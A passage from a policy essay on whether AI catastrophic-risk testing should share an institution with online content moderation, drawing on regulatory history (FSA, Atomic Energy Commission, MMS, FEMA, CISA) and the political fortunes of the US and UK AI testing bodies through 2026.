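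Comparisons with other countries don't settle the matter. The Netherlands had divided the two jobs by 2002, with the central bank responsible for solvency, yet in 2008 the Dutch state had to take over the Dutch operations of Fortis and put €10 billion into ING. Australia separated them in 1998, and its large banks came through the crisis without needing government capital.

Parliament divided the FSA's work in April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority, in the Bank of England, took over supervising the solvency of banks and insurers, and the new Financial Conduct Authority took over supervising how firms treated customers. No British bank of RBS's size has failed since, but banks also had to meet stricter international capital rules, so the division doesn't fully explain this. Having conduct as its main job didn't make the Financial Conduct Authority reliable. It failed to act in time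 on London Capital & Finance, an investment firm that collapsed in 2019 after about 11,600 people had put some £237 million into its bonds. A retired judge who investigated found that the authority had not supervised the firm effectively.

The split did make it easier to assign blame, because after 2013 nobody at the Prudential Regulation Authority could say that customer complaints had taken up the time meant for checking banks' capital.

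### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Promotion produced reactors that politicians could visit, while stricter safety rules mainly produced delays and costs. By the early 1970s, critics had said for years that the commission's rules were too weak. In hearings that began in 1972, engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted its assumptions about emergency cooling, the system meant to stop a reactor from melting after a leak.

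Congress split the commission in 1974, partly in response to such criticism. As Biber describes, safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while research and development went to what later became the Department of Energy. The new regulator had no duty to promote the industry, but it inherited most of the old commission's regulatory staff.

In March 1979, four years after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. An inquiry appointed by President Carter and led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that some of the old attitude of promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulator, and that officials were too absorbed in licensing plants to give safety the attention it needed. The staff's habits had changed much more slowly than the mandate Congress gave them. Even in a body created for safety, they could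 drift towards licensing because it was a visible task.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was an agency of about 1,600 people in the US Department of the Interior. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and regulated the safety of offshore drilling. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig caused about 4.9 million barrels of oil to spill into the Gulf of Mexico.

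Most commentators blamed the Minerals Management Service's weak oversight before the Deepwater Horizon explosion on its combined responsibility for leasing, revenue and safety. The results of leasing and revenue collection could be measured in dollars, while the accidents that safety work prevented were hard to see. The agency could also use some of its lease revenue to offset its budget, so strict regulation might have cost it money. Government investigators had found that staff at one of its inspection offices accepted meals, hunting trips and sports tickets from companies they oversaw. A month after the explosion, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced he would divide the agency because its missions conflicted. By October 2011, separate bodies were responsible for revenue, leasing and safety.

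The split disappointed people who had expected it to fix regulation. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the restructured safety bureau still had long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. No American well released nearly as much oil in the decade after Deepwater Horizon, but none had in the decades before it either.

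*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a dissertation that became a book in 2017, argues that the usual story about the Minerals Management Service (MMS) is largely wrong. Its revenue and offshore staff already worked in separate divisions, mostly in different states. The Interior Department had designed the agency that way in 1982 because an earlier agency, the US Geological Survey, had neglected revenue collection. For most of the MMS's history, its troubles were mainly in collecting revenue, and Carrigan traces them to poor coordination between the two divisions, so on his account the divisions were too separate.

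Leasing and safety regulation shared a division, and he accepts that they could conflict there. But officials had combined them because the two agencies that divided the work before 1982 had failed to coordinate it. He attributes the later emphasis on drilling mainly to politicians and the public, who wanted more domestic oil, and a separate safety agency would have faced the same political pressure.

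The gifts also fit his argument. An employee at the inspection office told investigators that nearly all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns. A new agency that recruits from those towns will hire people with the same friends.

### Carrigan's evidence from 144 agencies

Carrigan does not claim that combined agencies do well. For each of 144 federal agencies, he averaged the scores that its programmes received from the Bush administration between 2002 and 2008 for how fully they achieved their goals. He then added surveys from 2006 and 2008 that asked staff whether they knew how their work related to the agency's goals.

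| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulatory work | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Only regulatory work | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Both kinds | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

Agencies with both kinds of work scored about 9 points lower than the others, a gap that chance would seldom produce. Adjusting for funding and political leaning barely changed the gap. Still, scores varied widely between agencies, and the best combined agency scored 86.8.

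Combined agencies did about equally badly on their regulatory programmes, which averaged 49.0, and on their other programmes, which averaged 48.2. If one type of work regularly displaced the other, these averages should differ more. They could hide drift that harmed regulation in some agencies and favoured it in others, but they don't support the idea that regulation always suffers.

Confusion about goals explained only part of the lower scores. Carrigan concludes that such agencies also do worse because their work is harder to coordinate. He distinguishes an agency's goals from the tasks that serve them. Goals can conflict even when the tasks depend on each other. Leasing staff and safety inspectors, for example, want different things from an oilfield, but both must know what is under the seabed. Separating the staff reduces the conflict but makes it harder to share that knowledge. A combined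 agency can therefore perform poorly and still do better than two separate ones would.

His data can't prove this, because nobody observed the same agency both combined and divided. The scores may also reflect the politics of the administration that gave them, since agencies with more conservative leanings scored higher. The comparison may also be unfair to combined agencies, because each agency was scored on its own goals. If two separate agencies failed to warn each other about something, neither score would necessarily fall.

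For AI, his objection removes one argument against a combined body but offers little support for creating one. A government shouldn't assume that separation cures neglect, especially when politicians and the public demand that neglect. But he favors keeping conflicting goals together because the underlying tasks need close coordination. A government safety institute and an online safety regulator need far less coordination than leasing and inspection did, since neither controls the chatbots.

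### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The MMS and the Atomic Energy Commission both had to encourage an industry and restrain it, so success at one task could directly damage the other. Moderation and risk testing don't conflict in this way, since moderators gain nothing from a weak virology test and evaluators gain nothing from slow removal of abuse images. They do compete for money and attention, as the FSA's two jobs did. Deepwater Horizon is therefore a poor argument against a combined AI body, which wouldn't have the MMS's conflict of interest. It is a better warning about ministries that both promote AI and test it.

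History also rarely shows clearly whether splitting an agency helped. Governments usually split agencies after a disaster, and they tend to bring in new leaders, new rules and more money at the same time. Disasters are also rare, so a decade without one after a split would often have passed without one anyway. Critics of splits have a similar problem, because when a new regulator fails, as at Three Mile Island, nobody knows whether the old one would have done worse.

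Neglect would be harder to detect in AI than in these older industries. Investigators could examine the accounts of RBS or the wreckage of an oil rig and trace what the regulator had missed. But if a combined body ran a weak test for biological risk and no attack followed, its report might look much like one from a good test. Drift is therefore more worrying in AI, because it could last longer before anyone noticed.

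The task that is most visible may also change. Since AI agents began to break into companies, cyber testing has had news coverage and real incidents to check against, while biology testing has neither. Under the multitask model, even a safety institute with no moderation duties could drift from biology to cyber. Putting moderation in a separate institution would not prevent this, but a minimum budget for biology testing might.

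### When catastrophic risk becomes the mission

Work on disasters can also displace work on everyday harms. In the clearest example, American bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve, had almost the same two jobs as Britain's FSA. They were responsible for protecting borrowers and for keeping banks sound. After the financial crisis, as Carrigan recounts, Congress concluded that they had neglected consumers in favour of their core work. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, with its own head and a single purpose, but placed it formally inside the Federal Reserve. The FSA's board, by contrast, had seldom discussed the solvency of banks, so the nature of the tasks can't fully explain which one a regulator neglects.

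Tirole's theory explains this better than the simple model does, since whichever task outsiders use to judge an official can become the mission. In AI, career incentives may favour work on catastrophic risk. An engineer who finds a new way for a model to evade its safeguards can publish the result and perhaps get an offer from an AI company. A caseworker who orders the removal of 20 intimate pictures has helped 20 people, but outsiders will hardly notice. If engineers ran a combined body, they might well treat moderation as the dull part of the job. This prediction comes from theory, and no combined AI body has existed long enough to test it.

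Concentrating on the worst case can even leave an institution badly prepared for serious accidents. Before Three Mile Island, nuclear regulators had worried mostly about the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The Kemeny Commission found that they had paid too little attention to smaller leaks, which were more likely and developed more slowly. The accident began with a minor fault, after which a valve stuck open. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and nobody had made sure that other operators learned from it. AI evaluators should therefore read reports of minor misuse, which they can do without managing the people who write them.

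Neglect of moderation is more likely to be corrected than neglect of testing, because victims complain when a body neglects intimate images, but nobody may notice when it neglects biology tests. This is a reason to give testing stronger protection inside a combined body, but it doesn't justify letting managers take staff from moderation whenever they need people elsewhere.

The United States has tried to use the law to protect an agency's original task from this kind of drift. In 2003, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which responds to floods and hurricanes, became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, whose main concern was terrorism. Critics warned that ordinary disasters would get less attention. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people, and FEMA's response was slow and disorganised. Its leaders' inexperience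 was partly to blame, so the merger can't fully explain the poor response.

In 2006, Congress kept FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security but required that it remain a distinct body, and barred the secretary from substantially reducing its functions or diverting its resources to other work. These protections for FEMA's mission couldn't ensure that the agency was ready for every storm. When Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, FEMA had already used most of the supplies in its warehouse there on the previous hurricane.

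## Whether speech policy exposes risk testing to political attack

Congress could bar the homeland security secretary from raiding FEMA, but no such law protects an agency from a president or a Congress that wants it gone. People who want risk testing kept apart from moderation often have this danger in mind. They argue as follows:

1. Work on speech attracts partisan attack.
2. The attack spreads to the rest of the body's work.
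3. A testing body with no speech duties is spared.

The last premise is too strong if read strictly, since politicians can always find some reason to attack an agency. The argument still works if a separate testing body suffers noticeably less from these attacks than a combined one would. The best evidence comes from the United States, where the government has attacked both a security agency that once worked on election misinformation and a testing centre that never moderated content.

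### The Disinformation Governance Board

On 27 April 2022, the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that it had created a Disinformation Governance Board. The board was meant to coordinate how the department's agencies responded to false claims that affected their work, such as the lies smugglers tell migrants. It had no power to remove a post. Republicans compared it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and its director, Nina Jankowicz, received threats. The department suspended the board on 18 May and abolished it on 24 August.

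The department added to the outcry by giving the board an alarming name and explaining its duties only after the criticism had begun. But the board could not censor anyone, and the department still stopped its work after three weeks. This is strong evidence that speech work attracts political attack.

The attack on the board did little harm to the rest of the department at first. Congress raised the budget of the department's cybersecurity agency from about $2.6 billion in 2022 to $2.9 billion in 2023. Democrats held the presidency and both houses at the time, so the board's critics could embarrass the department but couldn't cut its funds. A combined AI body might likewise look safe for years and then lose a great deal after one election.

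Some speech work attracts hardly any partisan attack. The Take It Down Act, the law on intimate images, passed the Senate unanimously and then the House by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it. A few civil liberties groups warned that people would abuse it to get lawful material removed. The risk of attack comes mostly from work on political speech and disputed facts, so a combined body that handled only child abuse material and intimate images would be much less exposed than one that also handled election rumours.

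### CISA's election work

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects federal networks and helps the owners of power grids, water systems and voting systems protect theirs. Around the 2020 election, its staff also sent social media companies reports from state and local officials of false claims about voting. The companies decided for themselves whether to remove the posts. CISA also ran a web page that corrected rumours. After the vote, it published a statement in which election officials called the election the most secure in American history. Trump dismissed CISA's director, Chris Krebs, five days later.

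Republicans came to describe the forwarding of posts as censorship by proxy. They argued that a company may not feel free to ignore a government agency's request, even if the agency can't punish it for refusing. Former leaders of CISA denied that it had ever censored anyone. The courts didn't settle the matter, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court found that those suing CISA and other agencies lacked standing.

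By then CISA had mostly given up the work. The Indiana Citizen reports that the agency stepped away from monitoring social media for election officials, especially after a congressional report criticised it in 2023. The retreat didn't satisfy the agency's critics. In September 2023, about half of House Republicans voted for a failed amendment to cut CISA's budget by a quarter. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a conservative administration, proposed limiting the agency to securing networks and infrastructure, according to Democracy Docket's *Cybersecurity Agency Ends Support to Election Security Program*.

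The cuts began soon after Trump returned to office in January 2025 and signed an order against "federal censorship". In February, CISA placed on leave 17 people who had worked on election security. CyberScoop reported that managers were looking for people from the misinformation teams, including two who had moved to other jobs in the department within the previous four years.

Ten of the 17 were specialists who helped state and local officials protect election systems, and they reported to CISA's field operations division, according to iNFOnews' *US cyber agency puts election security staffers who worked with the states*. This is the clearest case of an attack spreading from speech to security, because these ten worked on the same elections as the misinformation staff but did a different job.

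A month later, CISA had paused all activities focused on election security. CISA (2025) explained in a letter to a congressman that it had reviewed its election work under the censorship order, "with a particular focus" on misinformation, and that the pause would last while it examined the rest. It had also ended federal funding for several activities of a centre that shared warnings about cyber threats among election offices. CISA promised that those offices could still get the general help it gave other infrastructure. Votebeat (2025) notes that the government had set up the centre in 2018, during Trump's first term, after an investigation into Russian interference.

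### What the speech work cost CISA

In May 2025, Trump proposed cutting CISA's budget of about $3 billion by $491 million, or 17%. His budget director, Russell Vought, justified the cut in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, accusing the agency of being "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems". Brandon Wales, a former executive director of CISA, had told Congress in January that the agency spent less than $2 million on misinformation when it last checked. The proposed cut was at least 245 times that amount.

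That ratio fits two explanations. The censorship charge may have been so damaging that a tiny programme put the whole agency at risk. Or the administration may have wanted a smaller agency anyway and used the charge as a pretext. The same proposal would have cut federal spending outside defence by about 23% and the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, so CISA's 17% cut was mild by comparison. But Trump also wanted to spend more on homeland security, so CISA did worse than most of its own department.

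The loss of staff is just as hard to attribute. CISA dismissed more than 130 people in February 2025, but Newsday describes this as part of mass firings of probationary federal employees. In April, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported a plan to remove some 1,300 employees and contractors, including some of the team that hunts for intruders in networks. Its sources said the White House was still angry about what it saw as the suppression of conservative views. By the following summer the agency had lost about a third of its workforce. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) links the loss to DOGE, the cost-cutting drive that affected most of the government.

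| Loss at CISA | Date | Size | Link to speech work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and former misinformation staff put on leave | February 2025 | 7 people | Direct |
| Election security specialists put on leave | February 2025 | 10 people | Spread from a neighbouring team |
| Staff on probation dismissed | February 2025 | More than 130 people | None shown; part of government-wide firings |
| Election security work paused | By March 2025 | The whole programme | Strong; followed a review under the censorship order |
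| Budget cut proposed for 2026 | May 2025 | $491 million | The main public justification |
| Total fall in staff | By mid-2026 | About a third | Partial at most |

The last row can be roughly compared with the federal civilian workforce as a whole, which shrank by about a tenth in 2025. At that rate, CISA would have lost around 330 of its roughly 3,300 employees, but it lost about 1,100. The censorship charge could explain many of the 770 or so additional departures, but not necessarily most, because agencies without a misinformation team also shrank faster than average. NASA lost about a fifth of its staff and the Department of Education nearly half.

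Trump also had a grievance against CISA unrelated to removing posts. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, relays the view that the agency became a target because it contradicted his false claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI testing body with no speech policy could offend a president in the same way, by publishing a finding that contradicts his claims.

The evidence that the political attack spread is therefore stronger for closely related work than for more distant work. The attack reached election security within weeks, and CISA's letter documents the connection. Its effect on work such as threat hunting is plausible but impossible to measure. Closing the programme late did little to protect CISA from further attack. According to Gizmodo, the White House repeated Vought's accusation in its budget summary for 2027 and again proposed to end work on misinformation.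 ASIS found that the budget documents gave two figures for the new cut, $707 million in the summary and about $360 million in the appendix.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*, describes a request for Congress's auditors to determine which abilities CISA lost when staff left. An answer would help because losing a few dozen people who knew how to find intruders would matter much more than losing 1,100 people from offices that duplicated one another.

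### The American institute's record on speech

In November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. The institute's main work was catastrophic risk evaluation. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on biology, hacking and software development. They also tested how well Claude's safeguards withstood jailbreaks.

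The institute came closest to content moderation in a November 2024 report on synthetic content. It described ways to label AI-generated images and text, trace where they came from and stop models from producing sexual images of children. Moderators use such tools, and labels can help people recognise political fakes. But the report's advice was voluntary and contained no rule about opinions.

Other parts of the government did mix the subjects. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests of their largest models and directed agencies to fight discrimination by algorithms. In July 2024, NIST published a guide to the risks of generative AI that listed help with chemical and biological weapons alongside hateful content and threats to "information integrity". A critic who read these documents quickly could easily have concluded that weapons tests and speech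 rules were parts of one programme. Legally, the two came under the same order and parent agency, though the institute's own staff did little work on speech.

### The renaming and the orders on "woke AI"

Three days after taking office, Trump ordered that American AI be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's outside research partners. The new agreement dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the expected skills, removed work on labelling synthetic content, and prioritized reducing ideological bias.

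For a few days in May, the institute looked likely to keep "safety" in its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that gave it largely the same responsibilities. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, seemed to like the basic idea. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he said at an awards ceremony that week that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?"

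In June, Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would drop "safety" from its name and become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He explained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives no example of censorship by the institute, which had never regulated anyone.

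Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This removed synthetic content from its agenda but left most of its evaluators' work unchanged. The centre lost its name and a minor line of work because of the accusation of censorship, but it kept its testing programme. Its annual funding from Congress has stayed at about $10 million since 2024.

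Within weeks, the same administration told the centre, in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points and followed its censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. In September the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek echoed misleading party narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre had done more work on political speech in the months after Lutnick's accusation than in the 19 months before it.

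This was measurement rather than content moderation, but someone still had to decide which narratives were misleading, just as someone has to decide which answers count as toxic. Hardly anyone in Washington objected when the narratives were Chinese, but a similar list of misleading American narratives would probably have ended the centre.

The Action Plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main guide to managing AI risks. An accompanying order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't control what companies sell to the public, but it gives those that want federal contracts a reason to adjust their models. The government had objected to political standards for AI but had now set one itself, and NIST and its testing centre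 were the obvious places to turn for technical help with it.

### "AI safety" as a cover for censorship

Lutnick was repeating a view already popular among technology investors. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that activists who had won control over social media rules would try to do the same to AI. He thought the stakes would be far higher because people would use AI for nearly everything, and he urged readers, "don't let the thought police suppress AI". In their 2024 platform, Republicans said Biden's order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. That December, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report called *Censorship's Next Frontier*.

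Vice-President JD Vance connected speech policy and AI safety most prominently, at the Paris summit in February 2025. He told the other delegations, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and promised that nobody would turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship".

People who hold this view have some evidence. In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures of German soldiers of 1943 as a racially mixed group, and Google stopped it from making pictures of people for several months. Google had tried to correct one bias in its model and introduced another. However, Google made that mistake without any order from a safety institute. The critics' better argument is that once a government can test every model before release, it could add a test of the model's politics. The "woke AI" order gives that worry some support, although it came from the critics' own side.

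They have not shown that anyone used a test for biological or cyber risk to suppress an opinion. Refusing to explain how to culture a pathogen does literally restrict speech, and biologists have good reason to complain when a classifier blocks their work. But the restriction applies to Democrats and Republicans alike.

Many people who worry about catastrophic risk want to keep its evaluation separate from content moderation to protect it from political attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for two decades that AI could cause human extinction, began calling his subject "AI notkilleveryoneism" because companies were using "safety" to mean keeping chatbots polite. People who favour separation argue that voters of every party want to prevent pandemics, so catastrophic risk evaluation can attract support that no speech policy could. They also argue that when a safety body takes a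 position on hate speech or election rumours, it gives voters who disagree a reason to distrust its work on pandemics.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was among the fiercest critics of the Disinformation Governance Board. In September 2025, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers of advanced AI submit their models to federal tests for catastrophic risks. Hawley would almost certainly have opposed the same bill if the testers had also had authority over misinformation.

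But catastrophic risk has become a partisan issue even when speech isn't involved. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated dangers to get rules that would hurt its competitors. He was attacking warnings about catastrophe, so a safety advocate can't avoid such attacks by refusing to discuss hate speech.

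### The American centre in 2026

By 2026, the American centre no longer had "safety" in its name, and its remit mostly covered weapons and hacking. If separation from speech policy protects a testing body from political attacks, the centre should have faced few of them that year.

In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as its director. He lost the post after four days. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him when it realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's explanation that it had decided to go in a different direction and had picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Neither account mentions speech.

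Fall resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reports that, according to a Commerce official, his appointment was always meant to be temporary, so his departure is weaker evidence of interference than Burns's removal. NIST's director took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

Between the two departures, the administration cut much of the public information about the centre's work. In May, the Commerce Department removed a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, administration officials told the centre to stop issuing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article,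 connects the instruction to fears that people would use advanced models for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. A week earlier, Trump had also signed an order setting up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, which some officials thought duplicated the centre's work.

The centre continued to publish some assessments after the reported instruction. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the instruction. In July the centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The centre seems to have published least about American models, which makes it harder to know whether American companies are being careful.

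Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much research as possible, and praised its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, complained that the centre had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship, which had been its only significant work on political speech. He also asked whether it would test future Chinese models for disinformation.

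In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the centre became CAISSI. In October, the White House planned to bring three of the centre's senior officials under two presidential advisers. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November, former officials were saying that the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally.

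An Associated Press story for ABC News put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer put it at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, and put British funding at almost six times that total. Both estimates imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

Moving the centre closer to the president could help it. Transformer reports that the centre had little influence when the administration restricted Anthropic's most powerful models earlier in the year, although its staff had apparently tested one of them days before. Officials closer to the decisions may find it easier to get their results read, and some observers told the Associated Press that the move might bring more money. Critics fear that the White House could soften or withhold findings that technology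 companies dislike. While the reports stay private, outsiders would have trouble knowing whether it had done so.

### How much protection separation gave

The centre's troubles in 2026 had several causes, including a director's former employer, secrecy about cyber weapons and a struggle over who controls AI policy. Separating testing from content moderation addresses none of these. In 2025, Lutnick made an accusation of censorship even though the centre had no speech duties. Lacking speech duties therefore does not by itself protect a testing body from political attack.

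The evidence still fits the weaker claim that a testing body with no role in speech policy suffers less from political attack. CISA's critics could point to posts that its staff had forwarded, and its election security programme ended within two months of Trump's return. The centre's critics had nothing comparable to point to, and it kept testing models under a new name. Republicans such as Budd could defend it without seeming to defend censorship. But the two bodies differ in too many other ways for this to be a fair comparison. CISA's budget was about 300 times as large, so there was far more to cut, and CISA had personally offended the president in 2020.

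Trump's order of June 2026 fits the argument for separation particularly badly. It gave the new classified tests of frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, an agency he had accused of censorship. That same month, the centre, which had almost no history of speech work, had to stop publishing. By then Trump's appointees were running CISA, and a president may care more about who controls an agency than about what it did six years earlier.

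Control also matters because evaluators produce findings that politicians want to use or hide. Mannix and Clark (2026), in *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections*, report that in 2025 political appointees wanted CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and pass the findings to the White House. The request shocked staff, and nobody acted on it. It required people who could break into machines and did not involve CISA's former misinformation team. An AI testing centre has similar skills and could receive a similar request, for example to find a flaw in the model of a company that the president dislikes.

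Keeping speech policy out of the centre would not help its director refuse political demands, but a fixed term of office or a legal duty to publish conclusions, with the dangerous details removed, might. Some members of Congress want to give the centre a firmer basis in law. A combined body would need those protections just as much, and would also face accusations of censorship.

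## Legitimacy and who may decide about speech

A combined body could answer accusations of censorship more easily if people accepted its right to decide on speech. That right depends on three kinds of legitimacy. An institution has legal authority when a law gives it the powers it uses. It has public acceptance when most people, including many who dislike a particular decision, think it is a proper body to decide. It has a fair procedure when it publishes its rules, explains its decisions and lets people appeal to someone who didn't make them.

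An institution can have legal authority, public acceptance, an appeals process or rule-makers chosen by the public, and lack the others. The Disinformation Governance Board needed little legal authority because it couldn't order anyone to remove anything, but it closed because it lacked public acceptance. A popular minister who phones a platform and gets a lawful post taken down may have public acceptance but has no legal authority. AI companies have a legal right to decide what their own chatbots write, and Anthropic hears appeals from users it bans, but the public never chose the people who write the rules.

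A strong legal basis doesn't settle whether oversight is legitimate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements for overseeing AI. Rost considers the EU's AI Act the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world but still calls its legitimacy "strained", partly because the Act treats the same face-recognition software as high-risk in a police station and low-risk in a photo app without explaining why in terms that the people affected can follow. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement.

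An institution also needs more legitimacy the more power it has over people. Anyone with an account can count how often a chatbot refuses to criticise a president, but ordering the company to change the chatbot's answers requires a statute.

### Why speech decisions call for openness

An official who enforces a rule against election falsehoods will eventually have to judge a claim about the government. If ministers can dismiss that official, people who lose their cases will suspect, sometimes correctly, that ministers decided the outcome. In May 2026, an American judge ordered federal officials to stop pressing Facebook and Apple to suppress a Facebook group and an app that carried information about immigration enforcement. The order covers informal pressure as well as formal demands, according to *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms?*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute,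 a think tank.

Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government may restrict speech only through a law, for one of a few listed purposes, and only as far as necessary. In free-expression review, an independent reviewer, usually a court, tests a restriction against those conditions. The reviewer has to see the rule, the post and the reasons for restricting it, so a secret rule is almost impossible to review.

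Ofcom meets much of this standard. Parliament gave it its powers, it consults the public on its codes of practice, either House can reject a code, and companies can appeal against its fines to a tribunal. It isn't fully independent of ministers, because the Online Safety Act lets a minister direct it to change a draft code for reasons such as national security. Ofcom also doesn't rule on individual complaints, so a user whose post a platform has deleted must complain to the platform.

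### Why weapons tests call for secrecy

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, that only governments could test models on national security questions, because the testers need "access to very sensitive knowledge". Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, named some sources of that knowledge in a letter to a select committee about the institute's renaming. He wrote that the institute's scientists assess dual-use abilities with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on computer security.

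Closeness to these agencies also saves time. If a test shows that a model can break into hospital networks, the people who defend the networks need to know that evening, and an immediate public report would help attackers too. Companies would also probably share less with testers who had to publish everything they saw. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

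The two jobs conflict most directly over how much to explain a decision. Someone whose political post is removed needs to know which sentence broke which rule. A user whose question about a virus sets off a safeguard classifier would like the same explanation, but a precise one would teach an attacker how to rephrase the question. The company can safely say little more than that the question touched on biological weapons.

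Evaluators also need some protection from ministers, as the American centre's troubles showed. But they can reach independent findings while working with security agencies every day, whereas a speech regulator that worked so closely with those agencies would have trouble persuading a government's critics that it was neutral.

### The UK institute's remit from 2023 to 2026

In its founding paper for the institute, DSIT turned the broad remit of 2023 into four subjects for early tests: dual-use abilities, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased answers, discrimination, manipulation and damage to democracy, but DSIT put large disinformation campaigns under dual-use abilities, alongside chemistry and cyber-crime. It also said the institute would not certify any system as safe.

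In its *AI Safety Summit introduction*, a guide to the Bletchley meeting, the UK government wrote that existing international and domestic processes could best deal with misinformation and bias. It was explaining the summit's narrow agenda rather than the institute's, but it evidently already doubted that every harm from AI belonged in one place.

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In his letter ten days later, he said that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks and that abilities relevant to national security had risen clearly over the previous 18 months. He also said that the change "brings us into line with public expectations", though he cited no survey. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) added that the name matched "the priorities they have always focussed on" and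 that the staff's work didn't centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. A spokesperson for his department went further in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, saying that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities".

This account is right about speech, since DSIT never asked the institute to decide what people may say. But it is wrong about bias, because DSIT listed biased answers and systemic discrimination among the first things the institute would probably test. Kyle also insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change. That could be true only if the staff had done little on bias by then, in which case excluding bias mainly withdrew a promise to work on it.

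The ministerial split came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office said it was taking over the institute, along with AI strategy and the civil service's use of AI, to speed up the transformation of public services. It said the culture department was gaining online safety and disinformation policy because the boundaries between print, broadcasting and social media had dissolved. It did not mention keeping speech policy away from security work in either explanation, so the separation looks like a by-product of a reorganisation with other aims. The reorganisation also put the people who test AI in the same department as the people who promote its use in government.

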